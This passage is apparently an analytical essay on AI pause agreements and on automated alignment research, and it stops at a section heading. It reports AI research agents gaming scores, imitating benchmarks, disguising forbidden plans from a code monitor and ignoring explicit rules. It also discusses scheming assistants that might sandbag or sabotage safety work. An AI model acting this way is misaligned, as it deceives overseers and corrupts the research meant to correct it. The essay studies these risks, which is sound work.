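Alexander writes of tens of billions of researcher-years of alignment work. The useful time would be much shorter if some of the work must be done in sequence. If 30% of it must be, the five-year pause can yield at most about 17 years of work at today's pace, however many AIs take part. If 5% must be, the limit is 100 years. The slower years before 2035 would add to both figures.

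Kokotajlo thinks a few months would not be enough to solve alignment, because misaligned models may hide their faults and researchers may have to scrap their design and start again several times. He doubts that humans alone could finish in ten years, but thinks a billion fast, trustworthy AI researchers plausibly could in a few years.

Overall, Kokotajlo expects that "we are not going to solve these problems in time." His pessimism is mainly about politics, as he thinks people would probably succeed if they carried out Plan A really well. Plan A puts the chance that it, or something like it, will happen at 5 to 20%. Multiplying ten years of delay by that chance gives an expected delay of six months to two years. Even if the plan does happen, Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15%.

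### If the agreement breaks down

Plan A holds back software while the number of chips keeps growing. Carlsmith worries about overhang in any period of restraint, and under Plan A it could be enormous. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson estimates that the world would have 100 times as much computing power in 2033 as in 2030, and 10,000 times as much by 2040. The AI Futures Project thinks each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year with 2030's computing power would take about two weeks if the agreement failed in 2033, and less than a day if it failed in 2040.

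How much this weakens the case for Plan A depends on how dangerous AI would be without the plan. For someone who thinks an uncontrolled intelligence explosion is 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster explosion adds little risk. But someone who expects no such explosion without the plan, and puts the risk of extinction at 10%, could conclude that a failed agreement would create most of the danger.

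The AI Futures Project proposes letting each country destroy the computing power the other has added since the agreement. New chips would stop working unless they kept receiving codes from the rival country. The US might also build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China might build its own in Canada, so that the rival could seize or destroy them with less risk of a world war. If both did this, each would be left with roughly the computing power it had before the agreement.

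Davidson doubts that either country would punish a violation by destroying the other's data centres, because it would lose its own in return. The fear of retaliation that prevents attacks in nuclear deterrence would here prevent enforcement. To stop the violator from quickly rebuilding, the punishing country would also have to destroy the violator's chip factories and robots, which by then could make up most of the physical economy.

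China would have a further reason to hesitate. In the scenario, it has more than half as much computing power as the US by 2040. If both sides destroyed their new data centres, they would be left with only the chips they had kept in storage, and China would have a tenth as much computing power as the US. A violator could also copy its models and methods elsewhere before the attack.

If an intelligence explosion lasted only days, even a short debate about whether to respond could take too long. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. The agreement would then depend on trustworthy AI, which it was meant to give people time to develop.

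### Freezing computing power instead

Davidson, who broadly supports Plan A, would start by banning new computing power and chip factories while letting AI improve slowly through better software. Governments could allow more chips later, but getting companies to destroy existing chips would be very hard. The drawback is that without more computing power, developers might turn to smaller, more efficient models whose reasoning nobody can read, instead of large models that reason in readable words.

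A rough calculation shows how much time a freeze could gain. Suppose someone expects dangerous AI in T years, while the computing power used for training grows g-fold a year and algorithms become a times as efficient. If computing power stops growing, better algorithms have to make up for it, and the forecast lengthens by

T·ln g/ln a.

If dangerous AI is five years away with computing power growing fivefold a year, a freeze adds 7.3 years when algorithms improve threefold a year and 4.5 years when they improve sixfold. If it is only two years away, a freeze adds 2.9 years at the threefold rate. Ho and colleagues estimated a halving time of eight months, which corresponds to just under threefold a year.

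Like any pause, the freeze could slow algorithmic progress, because some methods show their value only in large models. It could also speed progress up if companies moved chips from serving customers to running experiments, or if AI automated more of the research. The table starts from the five-year forecast with threefold progress and changes the rate when the freeze begins.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms after the freeze | Years until dangerous AI | Years gained |
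|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 5.9 | 0.9 |
| 3-fold | 12.3 | 7.3 |
| 2-fold | 19.5 | 14.5 |
| 1.5-fold | 33.4 | 28.4 |

A contributor to the scenario, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, guessed that heavy restrictions on the supply of chips would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. On these assumptions, a delay that long would require algorithmic progress to slow to between 1.5-fold and 2-fold a year. That is plausible if most progress depends on large experiments. Another commenter said about 90% of it does, but gave no source. If AI instead speeds up the search for better algorithms, a freeze on chips alone could gain less than a year.

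### How long both countries would keep to a pause

US rules that leave China free to race can increase the danger. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) adds a rival country to the earlier model. The total risk of catastrophe in this version is 80% if both countries race. A monthly cap on risk from the leader's AI raises the total to 97%, and limiting the leader's research to older models raises it to 87%, even though both rules lower the risk from the leader's own AI. Both rules slow the leader late in development, which gives the follower time to catch up and build equally dangerous AI.

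A one-year pause by the leader alone still lowers the risk to 29% if the leader moves the freed computing power to safety research. A one-year pause by both countries lowers it to 27%, which is hardly better. The advantage of an agreement is that it can last longer. A two-year pause by both countries lowers the risk to 7%, and a three-year pause lowers it to 2.3%.

These figures assume that the first country to reach top-expert-dominating AI also ends the danger from the other country's AI. If it doesn't, the risk after a two-year joint pause is 79%, because the second country still has to get through the dangerous period with less safety research to draw on.

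Each country would also have to resist cheating. Gan models the follower on the AI Futures Project's estimates for China, so it is six months behind the leader but would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. In the model, these figures imply that 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader's ideas.

During a joint pause, the capability gap stays the same but both countries keep adding chips, so a secret project that starts later moves faster. The follower could catch up in 12 months if it started when the pause began, 8.6 months if it started a year later and 5.74 months if it started after two years. The later the project starts, the less time the leader has to discover it and respond.

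Gan treats the decision to cheat as a game with these payoffs for each country:

| Outcome | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly while the other pauses | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the other advances | 0.6 |

If the other country discovers the cheating in time, it resumes development and both countries get the racing payoff of 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches 32%, since a 32% chance of 1.0 and a 68% chance of 3.2 average 2.5. The less time there is to discover a secret project, the more monitoring it takes to reach 32%.

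Monitoring also costs money, and neither country will spend more on it than the 1.5 it gains from a joint pause over a race. At Gan's assumed price, the cost of enough monitoring reaches that limit in month 18.9 of the pause, when the follower needs 6.9 months to catch up. After that, the countries would no longer agree to pay for it.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
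|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart its research | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower does as much safety research as the leader | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

Matched safety research makes a joint pause safer, so each country gains more by continuing the pause. The figure for cheap monitoring has a different meaning from the others because Gan's agreement ends after 36 months, and a country that started cheating from month 31.8 onward could not catch up before the planned restart.

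All these dates come well before the end of Plan A's five-year pause. However, Gan assumes that computing power grows fourfold a year, while Forethought quotes a supplement to Plan A in which it grows only about 1.3- to 2-fold a year from 2034. At those rates, computing power would take between 38 and 114 months to grow as much as it does in Gan's first 18.9 months. As a rough estimate, this slower growth might keep cooperation going for most or all of the five years.

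Plan A would also shorten the agreement by deliberately letting other countries catch up. If two countries are level, a secret project immediately puts the one that cheats ahead. Gan finds that an agreement between equals can work only if a small lead isn't decisive. If a decisive lead equals the first 12 months of full-speed progress, cooperation lasts until month 12.4, but if six months' worth is enough, the agreement never starts.

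Plan A's audits should catch far more than 32% of secret projects. At 32%, Gan's minimum, cheating would be unprofitable, but a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Nobody knows whether the more thorough monitoring would cost more than the countries were willing to pay.

Gan has no evidence for the payoffs or the cost of monitoring, so the model's results in months are not forecasts. The model assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm and that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. It also starts the pause at Automated Coder, well below the level at which Plan A would pause.

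Another assumption is that a country loses its strategic position as soon as the other overtakes it. In Gan's simulation, a leader that stays paused for the full three years is overtaken but still reaches top-expert-dominating AI first. The model therefore applies if even a temporary lead would let a country do serious harm. Its dates are less robust than its general result that, if chips keep accumulating, the time for responding to a secret project shrinks even when neither country's AI has improved.

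### A prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt

Gan's payoffs describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by advancing whatever the other does. Carlsmith argues that the AI race may instead be a stag hunt, in which each country prefers to hold back if the other does, but will advance if it expects the other to.

A change in the risks can turn one game into the other. In Gan's example, the chance of catastrophe is 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Suppose it is 40% if one advances and 50% if both do, while everything else stays the same. Gan's formulas then give these payoffs:

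| | The other country pauses | The other country advances |
|---|---|---|
| This country pauses | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| This country advances | 2.2 | 0.7 |

A country that expects the other to pause now prefers to pause too, because winning the race is worth less when the winner may lose control of its AI. If it expects the other to advance, it still prefers to advance. With these numbers, a country does better by pausing if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to pause. Gan's game becomes a stag hunt once the risk from a single country advancing exceeds 34%.

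In a stag hunt, neither country wants to cheat while it trusts the other to comply, so inspections mainly reassure each that the other has stopped and don't have to deter cheating. Growing computing power then matters less, though it could still make a nervous government more willing to race.

Leaders' incentives depend on how serious they believe the risk of losing control is. If Kokotajlo is right that China's leaders don't take this risk very seriously, they probably see something closer to a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement would need to strongly deter them from breaking it, even if American leaders saw a stag hunt. Published research on dangerous AI behaviour could therefore make an agreement easier to reach, provided both governments trusted it.

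A very high risk from racing can make the threat to resume racing unconvincing. When Gan uses the model's 80% risk in the game, the leader would rather stay paused than respond to cheating by racing. The threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research has made a race less deadly. At the usual cost of monitoring, cooperation then holds only until month 10.4. A country that fears AI that much would need another way to punish cheating, such as Plan A's threat to destroy data centres.

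### Who would hold power

Carlsmith also worries that restraint could concentrate power, since whoever can stop AI development may also be able to decide who resumes it. Kokotajlo fears that racing without an agreement could also concentrate power, with one to three companies taking over most of the world's work and choosing their AIs' values in private. Plan A tries to prevent this by making companies publish their research and letting others catch up. Anyone could then check whether a company had trained its AIs to favour its owners.

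The same openness would help China. Davidson expects Plan A to bring it level with the US in algorithms and much closer in computing power. If the agreement then collapsed and neither side destroyed the other's data centres, China would be much more likely to win the race, which he fears could end in a global dictatorship. He still thinks Plan A would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by more than it would increase the risk of such a dictatorship.

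The plan also leaves open how its members would settle disputes. A critic of the AI Futures Project complained that the plan describes in detail how governments would watch and destroy each other's computing power, but contains no procedures for making decisions. The members would have to decide which published algorithms were too dangerous to use and when to raise the limit on AI capability. Whoever controlled those decisions would have great power over every AI company in the world.

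In Alexander's account, governments would, around 2040, give the final say over matters such as the use of nuclear weapons to AIs they believed were fully aligned. Human leaders would still make ordinary policy, but the AIs could block a coup or an unprovoked attack. If people had misjudged the AIs, they might have no way to take that power back.

### The case for a longer halt

The governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants AI development to stop well before expert-level AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes postponing superintelligence until people can develop it safely, which could take decades. It includes a draft treaty and a series of smaller steps towards it. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) draws on MIRI's work to describe an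 international body that would enforce a ban on large training runs and restrict research. Countries might respond to violations with sanctions or by destroying the violator's infrastructure.

Scher acknowledges that inspectors, like those enforcing the proposed US rules, might struggle to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. The MIRI team also accepts that a halt would mean losing valuable uses of AI and the US lead, exposing some secrets to inspectors and creating some opportunities for authoritarian rule. It considers these drawbacks less serious than the danger of a race to superintelligence.

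A halt would avoid Plan A's biggest gamble, creating a vast number of expert-level AIs before anyone knows how to align them reliably. But researchers would have only weaker AI to help them. If existing models doubled the pace of safety research and 30% of the work was serial, a halt would need to last a little over eight years to match the 17 years of work that Plan A's pause could yield. If only 5% was serial, the halt would need to last 50 years. The case for a halt is therefore strongest if alignment depends on slow work that extra AIs can't speed up much, or if expert-level AIs can't be trusted to do alignment research.

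Some supporters of a halt would also restrict the publication of AI research. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that most technical progress comes from people sharing their ideas, so limits on data centres might not prevent extinction if researchers kept publishing more efficient algorithms. A member of the project answered that restricting publication would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out that if both governments secretly knew how to build superintelligence with few chips, each could do so without the other noticing.

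The project takes a halt seriously, and the same member said it "might even be better than Plan A." Its main reason for moving faster is that agreements tend not to last. Russia suspended the New START nuclear treaty in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. A halt lasting decades would have to survive many changes of government in both countries. But a failed halt could do less harm than a failed Plan A. Countries that had also stopped building AI chips would resume the race with roughly the computing power they had when they stopped, while under Plan A they could have 10,000 times as much.

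## Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Plan A and a longer halt both rely on AI to do some of the alignment research. The useful time they gain therefore depends on how much of that research AI can do and whether people can tell good results from bad ones.

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a new team that would learn within four years how to control AI much smarter than people, using 20% of the computing power the company had secured. The team meant to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then run it on vast amounts of computing power. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, said in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) that the team would ask this system to work out how to align superintelligence.

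OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024, before anyone could find out whether its plan would work. The promised computing power never arrived, and Leike and several others resigned, according to The Blaze's *OpenAI created the Superalignment team to help keep superintelligent AI safe*, which relies on a TechCrunch report. OpenAI now hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, Fortune reported. That system would do AI research in general, so it could speed up capability research as much as safety research.

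### The August 2026 experiment

Anthropic has since tested a narrower version of the idea. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents searched for ways to retrain small open models to misbehave less. The first version, published on 28 August, was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "Reliably" and limits the claim to failures that people already know how to measure.

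The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on ten failures, one at a time. For each failure, four other agents first surveyed the published research. Five research agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, each repeating the same cycle:

1. The agent read the survey and the other agents' results, searched the web and chose a training method.
2. It described the method in a short paper before it had any results.
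3. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, read the code and approved or rejected it.
4. The agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one high-end chip.
5. A separate program scored the trained model and showed all five agents the score.

Agents could use any training method and build their own training data, but they could not use the test questions or train the target model on answers from Claude or any other stronger model.

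On each benchmark, the score is the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closes:

(score after training − score before)/(1 − score before).

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to 1.0. Each failure has three to five benchmarks, and the overall score is the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each. With two benchmarks, for example, closing 90% of the gap on one and 10% on the other gives 30%, where an ordinary average would give 50%. If the model fails to improve on even one benchmark, the overall score is zero.

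Using several benchmarks was important. When the agents had only one benchmark for prompt injection, they closed 71% of the gap on it but only 2% on a second, and they made the model worse on a third.

| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed by the best method | Human ideas tested | Hours until the agents beat the best human idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of success | 96% | 5 | 0 |
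| Deception | States what it knows to be false under pressure | 82% | 6 | 9.7 |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data it is processing | 79% | 3 | 2.8 |
| Jailbreaks | Gives harmful help when a request is disguised | 67% | 7 | 14.5 |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% | 4 | 6.7 |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | 57% | None | – |
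| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% | 1 | 3.5 |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source does not support | 40% | None | – |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% | None | – |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 4 | 7.4 |

For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, though these were still far smaller than frontier models. They also did better in almost every comparison using Petri, a tool in which one AI tries to draw out bad behaviour over several turns of conversation.

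Petri scores also suggest that some of the agents' work achieved little. On Petri's ten-point scale, where higher is worse, the untrained model scored 7.5 for deception. A method from the middle of the agents' ranking reduced this to 5.4, and the winning method reduced it to 5.7. The difference between the two methods was well within the margin of error. The results for prompt injection were similar. Chen and colleagues tested only four methods for each of these two failures, so they could not tell whether the gains had levelled off.

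Anthropic says in its summary that the methods improved benchmark scores without degrading capabilities, but the paper's appendix shows that scores for following instructions fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. A method usually passed the capability check unless a score fell by more than about 11 to 13 points.

In two further experiments, twelve agents worked for a week on ten kinds of bad behaviour at once in larger models. On a 32-billion-parameter model, the top method scored 48 out of 100, but Chen and colleagues rejected it because the model refused too many harmless requests. The best acceptable method scored 22. On a 72-billion-parameter model, the agents found the best acceptable method 80 hours before the end, and none of their next 112 attempts beat it. More AI labour on a fixed target can therefore stop producing gains within days.

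### The comparison with human researchers

For seven of the ten failures, Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers. Each researcher had worked on AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea. They could use AI to find papers and help with the writing, but the idea had to be their own.

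The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. But Chen and colleagues do not regard this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers never saw a result and could not revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which would have scored well partly by luck. On reward hacking and social bias, every human idea scored zero. The scoring rule can give a zero if just one benchmark fails to improve, and a researcher who saw that result might have fixed the problem quickly.

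In Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the humans closed 20%. The agents' figure averages the best method from each of several runs, while the humans' figure averages all six of their ideas. Anthropic says the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, a much smaller advantage.

Calculating a research multiplier would require measuring how long the same researchers take to reach the same result with and without the agents. This experiment can't provide one because the humans stopped after writing a proposal. The five agents also worked for 6.4 hours each, or 32 hours in total, four times the eight hours a researcher could spend on one idea. At the paper's rates of about $4 an hour for an agent and $150 for a human, the agents' labour cost about $128 and a researcher's up to $1,200, excluding the cost of chips. The experiment is therefore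 better evidence that agents make it cheap to try many ideas than that they make alignment research several times faster.

Human ideas didn't help the agents much either. The agents did about as well in 30 runs that started from a human idea as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. Humans contributed mainly by choosing the failures and the benchmarks, which gave the agents something to improve.

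### An earlier experiment on a harder problem

The most striking result in automated alignment research came a few months earlier, in April 2026, on a problem closer to the one OpenAI's team had set out to solve. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asked whether AI models could speed up alignment research as they were already speeding up the development of their successors. Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested this in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's partly mistaken labels. The problem stands in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. Leike, who had since left OpenAI, was a co-author.

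A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it would if trained on correct labels. Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of agent work and about $18,000.

This comparison is fairer than the one in August, because the humans could run experiments and respond to the results. But it doesn't give a multiplier either, because two people adjusted known methods while nine agents could invent new ones, and nobody knows how long the humans would have needed to reach 0.97.

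Not all of the agents' discoveries worked on other tasks. The best one, found on chat data, also worked on mathematics and coding, but another failed on coding. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. It improved the result by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they implemented it badly, but so far the work has not produced a clear improvement in a commercial model.

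The agents earned some high scores without solving the intended problem. On the mathematics task, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so they could score well without learning anything from the weak teacher. Wen and colleagues concluded that the main bottleneck in alignment research was shifting from generating and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents could not exploit.

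That would limit the research multiplier in the same way that serial work does. For example, if designing and checking the evaluation took 40% of a project, agents that sped up only the rest could make the whole project at most 2.5 times as fast.

Other groups have automated similar fixes. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and certain jailbreaks with little human help. Like the agents in the August experiment, it worked on failures people could already measure.

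### Questions without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when agents have no score to improve. It used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was how language models' personas are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when new data differs from the data a model was built for. Only the first is close to alignment research.

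For each question, an agent running on Opus 4.8, the model used in Anthropic's August experiment, had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. In a survey beforehand, 9 of 11 collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The original authors said that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own and that a few minor results were interesting.

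The agents' failures were mostly due to poor judgement. They tested their best hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when the first results were disappointing, and settled for weaker claims. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose its approach after five hours. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, although neither thought its paper was good enough.

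AI reviewers told the agents about many of the problems that the human experts later raised. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of changing the research. One difficulty was that the AI reviews mixed the most damaging faults with many trivial ones. Since both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the AI reviewers recognised poor work or would have rejected any paper.

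Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Repeating one study with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, so the choice of model or software probably doesn't explain them. Both models have since been surpassed, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer ones.

Opus 4.8 could thus score higher than experienced researchers' untested proposals on seven alignment failures and still fail to write a publishable paper. In the August experiment, people had already decided what counted as success, and the agent learned within about an hour whether an idea had worked. A poor choice did little harm because the agent could try again. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents had to decide which hypothesis deserved more work, what evidence would settle the question and when an approach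 had failed.

Without a score, the results are also much harder for people to check. Anthropic's agents proposed 1,601 methods. A person would need about 40 working weeks to spend an hour reading each one, but the benchmarks ranked the methods automatically, so people could focus on those that scored highest. Open-ended papers have no such ranking. If an expert needed two days to review each one, a hundred papers would take most of a working year, even if the agents had written them all in a week.

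### What people can check

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts alignment research by how people can evaluate it. He is most hopeful about automating empirical work, where experiments show whether an idea succeeds, and formal work, such as mathematical proofs. Conceptual research is harder to automate safely. It includes arguments about whether an AI that behaves well in safe tests will also behave well when it could seize power. Nobody can safely test this by giving an AI a real chance to seize power, and experts disagree about the arguments.

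Carlsmith would therefore begin with research that people can check. AI systems could do a huge amount of empirical work on how behaviour in tests carries over to new situations, how to read a model's internal workings, and how AI can help people judge the output of other AI systems. People could then use the results to check conceptual research, both by judging the work itself and by examining the system that produced it. He thinks this has a real chance of succeeding, but warns that the effort could lack resources, as OpenAI's team reportedly did.

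Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute are more worried about the step from research that can be checked to research that can't. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), argue that an automated programme could produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment even if no AI tried to deceive anyone. Alignment research includes many tasks without clear criteria for success, and people and AI systems may miss the same mistakes.

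*Automated alignment is harder than you think* distinguishes this danger from sabotage and from failure to find a solution. Researchers who know they have no solution can refuse to build the next system. An undetected mistake is worse because they build the system believing it is safe. The more results a safety case depends on, the more likely such a mistake becomes. If it depends on 100 results and each has a 1% chance of containing a fatal mistake that reviewers miss, the chance of at least one is 63%, assuming the mistakes are independent.

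The disagreement is largely about what experiments on today's models can show about more capable AI. If they reveal general rules about how AI behaves in new situations, they will settle many questions that now look conceptual. But if more capable AI fails in new ways, even many successful experiments could give people false confidence.

There are further reasons to expect AI to speed up capability research more than safety research. A reader commenting on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* pointed out that developers can ultimately judge capabilities by objective measures such as revenue, while judgements about alignment depend on fallible people. Developers can also usually recover from a failed capability experiment. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability because its feedback is harder to get, especially when a failure appears only after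 days of work.

### If the assistant withholds effort or misleads

Carlsmith treats scheming as a separate problem. A scheming AI pretends to share people's aims while secretly pursuing its own, and as a research assistant it could deliberately do poor work or sabotage the research.

Even withheld effort could cancel the whole gain. In the worked example at the beginning, assistance alone gained eight months. If the assistant secretly did less on safety research and the safety multiplier fell from 2 to 1.5, the gain would be zero. At 1.2, assistance would lose almost five months. People could discover this on a task where they knew what good performance looked like, but on an open question they might conclude that the problem was just hard.

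An AI that produces misleading results could do more harm than one that withholds effort, because developers might rely on a false result to end a pause or release a model. Checks that catch honest mistakes may fail against sabotage, since a capable schemer would put its errors where it expected people not to look. Scored tasks offer some protection because a sabotaged method has to perform well on hidden tests, but the method could still do harm that the tests do not measure.

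### What "corrigible" and "limited" have to mean

Limited AI assistance can gain useful time only if the AI is corrigible in how it does research as well as in accepting shutdown. An assistant that stopped when told but falsified its results would still be working against its overseers. A corrigible assistant would have to report failures honestly and make a full effort on work that might be used to correct it, even when it could get away with less.

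The August experiment did not test whether the agents would resist being shut down or retrained, and none of the ten failures is about resistance to correction, though power seeking comes close. The experiment does offer some indirect evidence. A second monitoring system, which read the agents' work afterwards, found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of the 39, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In 10, it built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in 8, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating.

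None of the methods Chen and colleagues reported came from a cheating attempt. But the eight attempts at disguise show that an agent will sometimes work against a check just to improve its score. The 2.4% figure excludes any cheating the monitor missed. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

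Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, but their agents ignored explicit rules about exploration time and paper length. This looks like unreliability rather than resistance, but it still matters for corrigibility, because an instruction to correct a mistake is useful only if the agent follows it.

Whether an assistant counts as "limited" depends on the task as well as the model, because the task affects whether the assistant could get harmful errors past its overseers. Opus 4.8 may be limited enough to search for training methods when it cannot see the hidden tests and a monitor reads its code, but it could be too capable, or too unreliable, to write a safety assessment that nobody knows how to check. A general ceiling such as the nine-month rule therefore does not settle which research an assistant can safely do.

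Chen and colleagues restricted what the agents could access, but did not test whether an agent trying to sabotage the work could have succeeded. They did test whether an assistant can help align a model more capable than itself, which this route also requires. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Opus 4.8, which is slightly stronger on a general capability index (158 against 156) and had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. Training on the best set closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

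The winning set had only about 2,400 examples, and Anthropic calls it roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. That comparison favors Sonnet 5, which was trying to improve results on the same audit that measured its success. Chen and colleagues caution that the result covers only the ten failures and does not directly apply to alignment as a whole. They also did not check whether the improvement would survive the extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks that a developer would normally do before releasing a model.

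## How much AI already speeds up research inside the companies

Anthropic's agents can do some alignment research, but the company also uses Claude to build Claude's successors. AI assistance therefore helps people prepare for dangerous AI but also brings it closer. It gains useful time only if it speeds up safety research by a larger factor, m, than it speeds up capability research, c. AI companies have published a lot about how much work their systems do, but much less about how much this speeds up research.

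### The share of work that AI does

Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, the journalist Anjaly Raj reports in *AI is now building AI*. The figures come from the R&D Automation Index, which Anthropic introduced in September. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. Anthropic counts AI as leading at AL4, where it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, which means AI did at least large parts of it under close direction. None was at AL5.

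According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from internal work records, including Slack messages. Those models might overrate Claude's contribution, and written records can miss decisions people made in conversation.

Even an accurate estimate of the share of work AI does would not measure how much it speeds up research. If AI did 26% of the work without taking any human time and gave no help with the rest, people would finish projects about 1.35 times as fast. The actual speedup could be higher, because AI also helps with most of the rest, or lower, if the remaining work includes long waits for training runs.

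The 26% also covers AI research and development as a whole, so it does not show whether safety research gains more or less than capability research. The closest separate figures are for computing power. In one week of July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the portion used for AI-driven work. In Gan's model, safety research starts with a slightly larger share, about 9% of the computing power used for research. Anthropic cautions that safety research can take a lot of time without needing as much computing power as training a frontier model.

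In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. If the 12% share also applied to them, roughly 3,600 would have been doing safety work and 26,400 other work.

### A 52-fold gain on one task

Anthropic's most dramatic result comes from a test it runs on every model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites, runs and times the code, then tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the original code 4 times faster.

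The finished code ran 52 times faster than the starting code, which does not mean that Claude works 52 times faster than a person. The gain depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a real-world training speedup. The comparison between models is more informative, because each started from the same code.

Optimising code is also only part of research. If it takes up 10% of a project and AI makes that part 52 times faster, the whole project goes only 1.11 times as fast, because the other 90% takes as long as before.

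Anthropic has also tested how well AI models choose the next step in research. It selected 129 moments when its researchers, working with Claude, had taken a wrong turn in an open-ended investigation. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestions of the best model of November 2025 51% of the time and those of Mythos Preview 64% of the time. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude may therefore be useful for catching mistakes in research direction, but these results give little reason to let it choose the direction.

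### OpenAI's research intern

Based on its own measurements, OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.

Agents still often needed help with shorter tasks. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. We can't tell from this how much time the agents saved, because an intervention could be a one-line correction or an hour spent fixing the agent's work. The figures come from an AI classifier and exclude tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

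OpenAI's researchers used agents more in August than in January for every kind of research activity, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. Some of that increase may be due to new chips, since OpenAI's computing power has grown a great deal since 2025. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures because AI research has many bottlenecks.

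### Where the gains disappear

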